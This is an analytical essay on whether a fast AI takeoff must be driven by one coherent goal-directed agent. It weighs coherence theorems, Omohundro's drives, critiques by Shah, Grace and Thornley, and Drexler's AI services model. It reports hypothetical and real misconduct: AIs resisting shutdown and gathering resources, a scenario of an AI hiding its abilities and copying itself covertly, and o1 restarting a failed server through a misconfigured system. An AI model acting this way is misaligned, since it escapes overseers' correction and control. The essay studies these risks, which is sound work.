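# Whether a fast AI takeoff must be driven by one unified goal-directed agent

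## The argument from fast takeoff to misalignment, and where the single agent enters it

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers on AI risk disagree about how long this period would last. A slow takeoff would give people years or decades to notice problems, argue about them and pass laws. A fast takeoff would last days to months, too short for society to adjust step by step.

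The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive improvement, in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Designing AI is intellectual work, so AI systems good enough at it could help design better ones, which could then do the work better still. In an online debate published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the threshold for this process using *k*, a number from reactor physics. Suppose that each improvement leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of the same size. One initial improvement then yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in total. If *k* is below 1, the sum levels off at 1/(1 − *k*), so a *k* of 0.5 doubles the original gain. If *k* is above 1, the sum grows until something outside the loop, such as a shortage of hardware, stops it.

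This arithmetic does not depend on where the improvements happen. The chain could run inside one program that rewrites its own code, or through thousands of programs and laboratories that use each other's results. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reports the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how fast whole economies have grown: output doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. Many separate systems could together produce growth that fast.

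A takeoff could cause catastrophe in several ways. Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. In Yudkowsky's example, developers train an AI on pictures of smiling people to teach it to value happiness, and it fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Misuse means that people use a working AI to cause harm, as when a terrorist group gets its help in designing a pathogen. An accident is a failure in which nobody meant harm and the system had no wrong goal. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which Bostrom discusses, automated trading programs followed their instructions and helped cause US share prices to plunge within minutes.

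Structural causes lie in the incentives and relations among many actors, so harm follows even when each acts reasonably. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes a 1966 argument of this kind by a writer named Cade, that nations would have to surrender control to "mechanical ministers" or accept domination by nations that had already done so. These categories of causes overlap, and the Flash Crash could also count as structural, since the trouble lay partly in how the programs reacted to one another.

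### The argument in numbered steps

In its plainest form, the case for ranking misalignment first among these dangers runs as follows.

1. AI capability rises too fast for people to find and correct mistakes along the way.
2. Whoever or whatever is in the lead gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.
3. The leading capability is one unified agent with coherent, open-ended goals.
4. Those goals are probably not the ones its makers intended.

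Therefore, in a fast takeoff, AI pursuing unintended goals is the largest source of catastrophic risk, ahead of misuse, accidents and structural causes.

A unified agent is one system that makes all its choices to serve one set of goals. The single-agent premise is the claim that such an agent will be the leading capability, and it supports the conclusion in two ways. First, it makes unintended goals catastrophic, because an agent with a decisive advantage can impose its goals on everyone. Second, it reduces the competing dangers, because once one agent is in charge, nobody has enough control over it to misuse it, and rivalry among companies and states has little effect on the outcome. Without the premise, unintended goals could still do enormous harm, but ranking them as the greatest danger would need a separate argument.

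Bostrom supports the claim about unintended goals with the orthogonality thesis: a system of any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, so high intelligence does not guarantee good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis adds that agents with very different final goals have reason to take many of the same intermediate steps. Among these he lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) maps the central argument of Bostrom's book as a set of named premises. In one of them, "a seed superintelligence" has the means to bring any resource on Earth, humans included, under its control. The singular wording introduces a single agent before any argument about its goals begins.

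### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of a runaway process predates that of a runaway agent. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

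Good's reasoning requires a machine that is very good at design, but not one that rewrites itself or has its own aims. He expected ultraintelligent machines, in the plural, to design all the later ones, and a series of design tools directed by human engineers would also satisfy the argument. Only his remark about docility suggests that a machine might resist. Muehlhauser records that Good was more explicit elsewhere. In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", and in 1970 he described a machine that recommends its own operators and later replaces them with robots, so that nobody can switch it off. He concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation". The machine he described in 1970 plans ahead and protects itself, but the explosion argument alone gives no reason to expect such a machine.

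Yudkowsky explicitly defended the premise in 2008, when he and Hanson spent several weeks arguing on a shared blog about whether AI could "foom", their word for explosive growth in capability. Yudkowsky thought the likely result was "a single coherent cognitive system that goes FOOM" by improving itself. He summarised Hanson's rival picture as a large and varied population of AIs that trade knowledge and skills and improve together. Each is expert in its own field, and none could do the whole job alone.

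Yudkowsky doubted the rival picture for several reasons. He argued that skill in a field like biological research draws on the whole mind, so an AI good enough to replace a researcher would also be able to learn many other jobs. He compared an AI that good at only one job to a global economy that could make only toasters. He also thought AIs of different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned. Two programs that each form a concept of an apple will store it in incompatible ways, and in 2008 a developer could get raw data for a new program but no ready-made knowledge to plug into it. Improvements in code would be hard to exchange too, because a program can modify itself far more easily than it can sell the modification to a program with a different design. Gains would therefore stay in the system that made them and compound there.

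Hanson agreed that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", meaning whether growth would be concentrated in one place. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most basic design choices, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge it holds. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers share standards, then the whole AI industry could grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, one project would need many architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each made a system twice as effective would multiply its power by about a million, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough to take over the world.

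Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about more than speed. Hanson thought historical trends were reason enough to watch for a transition, some years long, to global growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky allowed that the argument would still hold if a foom took two years, well outside the days-to-months range. His case for danger also did not depend entirely on a single AI winning. He replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not pull ahead of one another than to argue that AIs as a group will not pull ahead of humans. This version of the argument does not require a single agent, but the AIs would have to see a common benefit in pushing humans aside and coordinate to do it. Hanson objected that AIs would depend on legal and economic institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by turning on humans.

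The argument from barriers to trade also has a gap that matters more now than it did in 2008, when every ambitious AI project had its own incompatible design. Yudkowsky made an exception for AIs that share a design and are built to exchange what they learn. A team of copies of one model fits that exception, so the barriers give little reason to expect a lone system to outpace such a team.

None of this concerns goals, which Yudkowsky explained separately. In his account, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its values drift as it does so, until it can guarantee that further changes will leave them intact. From then on, its values stay fixed. This explains how goals could become permanent in a system that already has them, but not why the system would have goals of its own in the first place.

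Most later writers take their vocabulary from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In it, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for world domination. A head start of months might be enough, because the leading system could use the time to stop its rivals. It could then establish a singleton, which Bostrom defines as a world order with "only one effective agency" at the highest level of decision-making. A singleton need not be an AI, and Bostrom also discusses unification by treaty.

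But the holder of the decisive advantage changes over the course of the book. When Bostrom asks how large the successful project will be, the holder is an organisation of people and machines. In the preface, it is "a superintelligent agent that attains a decisive advantage", and an unfriendly one would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. Bostrom also discusses collective forms of superintelligence, AI tools and worlds with many competing powers. But in his main argument, in which humanity gets one chance and its fate is then sealed, he takes for granted that whatever holds the advantage has preferences and will defend them.

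### Four properties that can come apart

The single-agent premise combines four properties. The leading capability belongs to one system. That system is goal-directed, meaning it chooses actions to bring about an outcome and changes them when they stop working. Its goals are coherent, meaning its preferences stay consistent across situations and an observer could predict its behaviour from a single ranking of outcomes. Its goals are also open-ended, with no limit on time, resources or scope. Familiar things have some of these properties but not others.

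| | One system | Goal-directed | Coherent goals | Open-ended goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation program | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person | Yes | Yes | In part | Often |
| Large company | No | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Agent in the premise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose moves because they led towards a win, changed its plan when Kasparov blocked it and ranked positions on one scale. It was better at its task than any human, but that task did not extend beyond the game. Humans are evidence that great power does not require coherence. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions (numerical scores that rank every outcome). Humans came to dominate the planet anyway. Some theorists counter with coherence theorems,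 mathematical results on which an agent with inconsistent preferences can end up worse off because of them. They infer that very capable agents will make their preferences consistent.

Each property also adds something different to the danger. Because the agent is one system, a mistake in its goals affects everything it does, whereas several independent systems might catch one another's errors, unless they all share the same flaw. Goal-direction turns an error into resistance, because a goal-directed system looks for another route when people block the first. Coherence would make that resistance consistent across situations. Open-endedness gives the agent a continuing reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, while a program with a limited task, such as translating one page, has little use for more computing power. A finding that today's AI systems have inconsistent preferences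 would therefore weaken the coherence part of the premise but not the other parts.

### A developer in the lead and an agent in charge

The claim that one developer gets far ahead of the others is easy to confuse with the claim that one AI agent ends up deciding what happens, and much writing on takeoff moves between the two. Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an example of the first without the second. UberTool Corp, an imaginary company, owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself, continues improving the tools for as long as it can, and emerges with costs so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Its staff and tools achieve recursive improvement and a decisive lead without any AI agent.

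Hanson did not find UberTool plausible. The closest real attempt was by the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones, and he doubted that an AI could do what UberTool could not. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he expressed the same doubt about "one AI team" going from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks. This doubt is about how far one team could get ahead, and it would apply whether the team had built an agent or a set of tools.

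A later exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an alignment researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, shows how the argument shifts from a company in the lead to an agent in charge. Yudkowsky predicted that an explicit project to build general AI would end the world. In his scenario, the developers deploy an AI to improve itself and give it ten times the computing power. It becomes deeply general, works out that it should hide its abilities, and builds a concealed copy elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possible path, and he offered it to show that small technical steps can have abrupt effects. The scenario does not show that a leading company would end up with an agent of this kind.

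The distinction affects which risk takes priority. A developer could lead with a large collection of bounded systems, similar to the arrangement that *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offered as an alternative to self-improving "unitary agents". Much would then depend on what the people running the company want, and misuse would become a higher priority. A single AI could also gain a lead even if its developer had no great lead. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that one AI might seize all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defend it against other AIs.

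### What evidence can bear on a "must"

None of the three classic sources defends the claim that one unified agent *must* drive a fast takeoff. Good's argument does not depend on it, Yudkowsky called a single system "likely", and Bostrom discussed alternatives. But the inference from fast takeoff to misalignment as the dominant risk is only as strong as the premise that a single agent drives the takeoff, and anyone who treats that premise as settled is in practice reading it as a "must". One possible counterexample is enough to refute that strict reading. A looser and more interesting reading is that other routes are possible, but competition, cost or engineering will push developers towards a single agent. Evidence against the strict reading may not refute this one.

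Only a theorem could establish the strict claim that a fast takeoff requires a single agent, and it would do so only for systems that satisfy its assumptions. Whether a real AI has the kind of preferences a theorem describes is an empirical question. A design proposal could refute the claim by showing that a system of bounded parts could improve AI rapidly, but the design alone would not show whether anyone would build that system or whether it would keep pace with an agent. Growth models can produce a fast takeoff from equations that contain no agent. This doesn't show that an agent is unnecessary, because a variable for research output could represent the work of one mind or of a million programs.

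Controlled experiments can measure whether existing systems have coherent goals and whether groups of agents behave like one agent. They are good for refuting claims such as "capable systems always have consistent preferences", but a trend among the systems tested may not hold for more capable ones. Observing real agent teams shows how they behave on projects with real money and deadlines, which laboratory tests lack. If such teams speed up AI research, that is direct evidence that recursive improvement can run through many agents. It would not rule out one agent taking over the process later, and a successful team may itself act as a single agent with goals that nobody assigned.

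## Theoretical arguments that a very capable system must be a coherent agent

The mathematical case for the single-agent premise begins with a result about rational choice. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single numerical scale can describe everything a decision-maker chooses. Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. (A certain outcome is a lottery with a probability of 100%.) It has four axioms:

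- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. Either it prefers one of them or it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, and the same holds for any other odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that the odds stop mattering.

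An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function describes its choices. The function gives each outcome a number, and the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is.

We can calculate an agent's utilities by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, then finding the gamble between those two that the agent considers exactly as good as each outcome in between. For example, if the outcomes are a house, a car and nothing, and the agent is indifferent between a certain car and a 30% chance of a house, the car has a utility of 0.3. A 50% chance of a car then has an expected utility of 0.15, so the agent must prefer a 20% chance of a house, which has an expected utility of 0.2.

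The theorem gives no reason to obey the axioms. The usual argument for obeying them is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with inconsistent preferences poorer. Suppose an agent prefers a blue car to a red one, a green car to a blue one and a red car to a green one, and will pay $10 to swap its car for one it prefers. It starts with a red car and $1,000. A dealer swaps the red car for a blue one, then a green one, then a red one, and charges $10 each time, so the agent ends up with the car it started with and $970. After 33 such rounds it has the red car and $10, even though it preferred each new car to the one it gave up.

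Many writers on AI risk generalise from such cases. They argue that a system much smarter than people would notice and fix any inconsistency that people could see was leaving it worse off. They therefore expect it to behave like an agent that maximises expected utility.

### From a goal to self-protection

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, turned this reasoning into an argument about danger. It starts by defining an AI as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Omohundro argues that such a system benefits from a model of how it works, because it can use the model to improve itself. Improving itself gives it a reason to clarify its goals and turn them into a utility function. It will then protect that function from changes, because a version of itself with different goals would be worse at achieving its current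 ones. It will also protect itself and gather resources, because most goals are easier to reach if it keeps running and has plenty of resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and expects them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

The standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued for self-protection in a single step. A robot that is off plays no chess, so it should try to stay on. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot also wants computing power and money, because both would improve its play. Such an agent has reason to make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one matters less. It would still protect itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of its copies' commitment.

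The strength of these drives depends on the scope of the goal. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins over the next ten years, that it would win 100,000 if nobody interfered, and that there is a 10% chance its owner will switch it off for good tomorrow. Preventing that would gain it 10,000 wins in expectation, which justifies a great deal of effort. Now suppose its utility depends only on the current game, which ends in an hour. Being shut down tomorrow would not reduce its utility. Both robots satisfy all four axioms, so coherence can't explain why only the first has a reason to resist.

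### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned an earlier step in the argument. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) begins by constructing, for any system, a utility function that the system maximises. The function *U*(*h*, *a*) equals 1 if the system would take action *a* after world history *h*, and 0 otherwise, so the system gets the highest possible score at every step. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function of this kind, and so does a program that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Nobody can run a money pump on the twitching robot, because there is nothing it would pay for.

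The construction works because the theorem allows an "outcome" to be a whole history of the world. An agent that starts with a red car and trades its way back to one may simply like the round trip, just as a traveller can sensibly pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home. The axioms rule out more behaviour if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, but Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI's preferences would be about snapshots. Shah also pointed out that Omohundro's argument assumes a system with goals and derives a utility function from them. The argument can't be reversed to show that a system with a utility function must have goals in the ordinary sense.

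Drexler makes a similar point with examples closer to real software. A system satisfies the axioms if it never acts, if it values all outcomes equally, or if it acts only once and so has no chance to be inconsistent. A translation program is a fixed function from one text to another. Developers can put any amount of knowledge and reasoning into it without giving it preferences about the world outside the text.

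Shah concluded only that a system's intelligence does not by itself imply that it has goals. Shah agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, and treated people's reasons for building goal-directed systems as a separate question.

One reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), accepts the logic but holds that Shah missed a connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity is one plausible connection. A utility function that lists the right twitch for every possible history is as long as the list and predicts nothing new. "Win at chess" is short, and it predicts a program's moves in positions nobody has seen. A system can reasonably be called goal-directed if a short utility function predicts what it will do in new situations. Shah similarly expected a system that explicitly calculates a utility function to pursue goals most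 of the time, since the function would have to be fairly simple.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gave the fullest reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), which made two objections. First, although Shah had shown that coherence rules out no behaviour, it could still make some behaviour much more likely. Second, if a system's internal preferences conflict, it doesn't matter that an observer can rationalise what the system does. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, but they will probably settle their dispute and drive off.

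Grace also imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 membership gave. Although some utility function fits this sequence, if the program cares about gym access and money but weighs them differently in each comparison, both it and its makers have a reason to change it. Grace expects the repaired program to resemble the old one with less waste. An agent that values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on twelve, and is unlikely to start preferring an elaborate sequence of purchases. A system that wastes less pushes harder in one direction, so on average coherence should make systems more goal-directed.

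This restores a weaker version of the original argument, though Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, cautions that it may be weak. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make inconsistent choices between gambles. Attempts to repair inconsistent preferences can also fail. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it values oranges and lowers their value to match pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so a dealer could still profit by trading with it around that cycle.

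Grace's reply also applies only to systems that already have something like preferences about ordinary things such as money or gym access. Training could supply these preferences. If developers reward a system for its results, a preference for running in circles will reduce its reward and is unlikely to last. This is a good reason to expect some AIs to care about outcomes, but it depends on how developers train them and doesn't follow from decision theory alone.

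### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further and denied that the theorems support even the first step, from avoiding exploitation to maximising utility. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which Thornley published as EJT, argues that none of the results other writers had cited shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments, which use sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs about probabilities but not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps do connect preferences with exploitation, but they aren't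 theorems because they depend on assumptions about how the agent will respond to offers.

The weak point in the argument is the assumption of completeness, which says that an agent comparing any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. Many people still wouldn't, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has no utility function, because a utility function would rank the egg above, below or equal to the album.

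A money pump could exploit such an agent in two swaps. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album, which it doesn't consider worse. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, which it also doesn't consider worse, and has lost a dollar for nothing. But it was free to refuse either swap, and Thornley describes a simple policy that protects it: the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading away the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. An agent without that foresight may still lose money, but only because of its ignorance.

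The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but those for the three axioms other than completeness assume completeness. If Thornley is right, an agent could be very capable, and safe from exploitation by any dealer, without having a single ranking of outcomes. Such an agent would lack the third property in the single-agent premise.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *There are no coherence theorems* called the title wrong and thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of building coherence arguments. The complaint about the title is mostly a dispute over what to call a coherence theorem. A more substantial worry is that Thornley's policy relies on memory. Once the agent has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it acts as though it prefers the album to the egg alone. A long series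 of such choices might close many of the gaps in its preferences and leave it looking much like an agent with complete preferences. Still, the policy doesn't determine which way the gaps will close, and an agent that faces few such choices will keep most of them.

### Pseudo-agents and bounded goals

Maximising utility exactly would take far more computation than any physical system could perform. Grace therefore calls every real system that pushes towards a goal a pseudo-agent. Pseudo-agents range from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also opens and closes the windows, to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68°F. Grace is most interested in "weak pseudo-agents", which reliably bring about some result but do not look for new ways to achieve it. A household robot could keep a house tidy by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north".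 Nothing would push it to become more coherent unless some of those rules concerned its own design.

Buyers will want some goal-direction, because a system that works out the steps to an objective saves them the planning. But if utility maximisers tend to cause serious damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, buyers also have a reason to choose systems that are much less goal-directed. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

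One reply is that humans are pseudo-agents too, and Grace concedes that they seem close enough to utility maximisers to be alarming. How much goal-direction it would take to cause a disaster is an empirical question, so neither the inconsistency of today's models nor a trend towards consistency is enough to show whether AI systems will be dangerous.

Drexler accepts that a very capable system can have goals but questions how broad those goals must be. He observes that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that even a superintelligent system could have a small goal. Bostrom himself tied the drives towards self-preservation and acquiring resources to agents whose "final goals concern the future". Greater intelligence would not give a translation system goals beyond the sentence it is translating, and developers can train systems not to waste effort stockpiling resources for a task of limited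 scope and duration.

Drexler also reports that around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky noted that even a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. A time limit alone doesn't prevent this. Suppose the one-hour chess robot has a 99% chance of winning and could raise it to 99.9% by taking over other people's computers. A robot whose only goal is to win will take them, but it won't if its designers subtract the equivalent of two percentage points for using any outside computer. Bounded goals therefore need limits on resource use, or penalties for it, as well as an end date. Setting these correctly is itself an alignment problem, though a smaller one than specifying everything people value.

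Drexler accepts that a world of bounded systems would show tendencies like those Omohundro described, because useful software survives, companies compete for resources, and developers keep improving their technology. He calls these system-level tendencies tropisms, the biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light, and compares the whole to an economy, which acquires resources without having a will. The comparison is fair to the extent that an economy as a whole doesn't foresee a regulator's restrictions and plan to prevent them. But individual firms do, and AI systems that served those firms could help them.

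### Consistent parts and an inconsistent whole

The argument so far has concerned one system. If many systems drive a takeoff, each could satisfy the axioms while the group does not. Suppose a company lets three AI systems vote on whether to use its computing cluster to improve chips, data or training methods. Each system has a utility for each project.

| | Chips | Data | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
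| System 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| System 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| System 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Each system has a consistent ranking, but systems 1 and 3 prefer chips to data, systems 1 and 2 prefer data to training, and systems 2 and 3 prefer training to chips. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. If the group pays $10 for every switch that a majority supports, it behaves like the agent with the cars.

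Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the group first compares chips with data and then compares the winner with training, training wins. If it compares data with training first, chips win. A member with a consistent goal could therefore steer the group even if the group as a whole has no consistent goal.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about when a group does have a utility function of its own. Suppose that everyone agrees on the probabilities and that three conditions hold. Each member satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The group's own preferences satisfy them too. And if every member likes one lottery at least as much as another, then so does the group, with a strict preference if any member has one. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

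*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the members' utilities and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are positive weights. With equal weights, the three systems score data at 19, training at 15 and chips at 12, and the circle disappears. If system 3 counts double, training comes first with 25, ahead of data with 19 and chips with 14.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group is coherent, so it doesn't show that rational parts must add up to a rational whole. The committee that votes by majority doesn't meet this assumption. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, because each member's utility scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of system 3's numbers by ten, for example, would describe the same preferences. This is why Drexler writes that there is "no canonical way to aggregate utilities over agents". If the members also disagree about probabilities, the group generally can't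 be coherent and still respect every unanimous preference.

A group can still act as if it had one utility function if its members share the same goal and beliefs and differ only in the work they do, or if one member makes all the decisions. It can also do so if the members agree on fixed weights for each member's goals and can enforce the agreement through a manager, a contract or payments to those who lose out. Rational members have a reason to seek such an agreement, because cycling through the same choices leaves them all worse off. The pressure towards coherence that Grace described for a single agent can therefore act on groups too, as long as they can negotiate.

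Drexler answers that designers can prevent this. A fixed function cannot bargain or adapt its behaviour to another system's purposes. Designers can also set systems against each other, with one proposing plans and another criticising them, so that their failure to cooperate is useful to the people in charge. He adds that a person can consult one member of a group without the others, which nobody can do with a single agent. These are good reasons to reject the claim that a group of AIs must be one agent, but weaker reasons to think that a particular group won't become one. Drexler calls the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour a real concern.

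Copies of a single model might all inherit the same goal from training, which would nearly meet the condition of shared goals. But if each copy mainly pursues its assigned task, a copy assigned to propose ideas and one assigned to criticize them will have different goals even though their code is identical.

### The selection argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a separate argument, which needs no theorem about rational choice, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they say that a system "wants" something, with or without human-style feelings, if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change.

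They claim that training on hard tasks will produce this behaviour because it works. *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, traces the idea through a series of examples. A thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 67°F will run the heater forever, because it can't detect that its action is failing. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre kept moving a digger wasp's cricket while she inspected her burrow, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again some forty times, though a wasp from another colony changed her routine after two or three rounds. A beaver can probably do better, fetching a different kind of twig when rotten ones break. A driver who has learned a street map can plan new routes, unlike one who has memorised a list of turns. At each step, a system that predicts consequences and searches for actions with good ones can overcome more obstacles than one that follows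 rules. Even a little of this ability helps, so training can build it up gradually.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* argues that harder tasks require more initiative. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease without much initiative, if some simple drug is enough. They find this harder to believe for cancer, and harder still for ageing, which they think would take a system that identifies the knowledge it lacks, designs its own experiments and persists through failure. They also cite a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured management system, used it to launch a new copy of the server and had that copy print out the secret text. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, nobody had trained o1 to be a hacker, and its persistence came from training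 on puzzles in general.

Even if the argument is correct, a system might not want what its developers intended. Similarly, evolution gave humans desires for food and sex that used to lead to more descendants, but humans later invented birth control.

This is a better argument for goal-direction than any based on the theorems, because it explains where goals would come from. It is also a reply to Grace's example of the rule-following household robot, because that robot would fail in a house its rules didn't cover.

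*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of the book, accepts that a hostile AI could destroy humanity but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. The behavioural definition weakens this objection, because o1 did the same things whether or not it wanted anything.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that the word "goal" covers two different things. He argues that evolved creatures have a deep impulse to preserve themselves and other drives that persist in every context, while AI systems have narrow targets that depend on the context. A language model, for example, does nothing until someone prompts it. This describes a chatbot better than an agent that works for days on one assignment, but the difference between evolution and training is real. Evolution selects for survival across a whole lifetime because an animal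 that dies young leaves no descendants, whereas training selects for success at tasks that end. Training therefore favors persistence within a task much more than it favors goals that extend beyond it.

It is also possible to plan without wanting to carry out the plan. Soares made an earlier version of the argument in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), and one reader replied that people can devise plans to destroy the world without wishing to do so. Another participant read the post as a response to people who point out that language models don't want much. On this reading, Soares never expected them to, and expected systems that do want things to arrive later. A more precise version of the critics' claim, also from the discussion, is that language models seem to have no preferences that stay coherent over time unless someone connects them to software meant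 to produce such preferences. This version allows that a model and the software around it could together be goal-directed.

Because training rewards whatever earns a high score, a system might also come to pursue the score itself, or anything that reliably accompanied it during training, instead of the outcome of the task. Either could become an open-ended goal, which would be dangerous. But whether this happened would depend on details of the training, and could not be predicted from the difficulty of the task alone.

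The selection argument gives the least support to the claim that there must be a single agent. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any mind could match humanity's achievements "without having some tenacity within it", and they credit those achievements to tenacious individuals and institutions. But an institution can pursue a cure for decades while its staff come and go, each doing a job with a defined end. If hard problems require persistence, such an organisation could supply it, with people deciding what to try next and AI systems doing the work.

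## The AI services proposal: fast progress without a self-improving agent

Drexler's alternative to the self-improving agent applies this division of labour to AI research. Shah's summary of Drexler defines an AI service as a system that produces bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation programs and programs that suggest chip designs are both services. In Drexler's model, called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a growing collection of services sets off an intelligence explosion and reaches superintelligence without any program rewriting itself.

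### How services could improve one another

Drexler observes that AI researchers devise training methods, write benchmarks, search for better network architectures and design chips, and that nobody has to be good at all of these to be useful at one. He assumes that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up every human task, bit by bit. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so he concludes that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all of AI research. Anyone who expects AI to surpass humans at everything already accepts his assumption.

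Some of this automation existed when Drexler wrote. Programs could tune neural network settings and discover better training rules and architectures. People still had to define the range of possibilities a program searched, and Drexler expected this to depend on human insight for some time.

Each service can make the others better. Suppose an architecture-search service finds a design for a better coding model. Developers use that model to automate benchmark writing, and the new benchmarks help the search service identify good designs.

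Suppose developing a new generation of models takes 100 days, divided equally among five tasks done one after another. If AI services cut one task to a single day, the total falls to 81 days. Cutting four tasks to a day each reduces it to 24 days, about four times as fast as at the start. Cutting the fifth as well reduces it to 5 days, nearly five times faster again. Because much of the speedup comes with the last task, a fast takeoff through services would require them to cover almost all of AI research.

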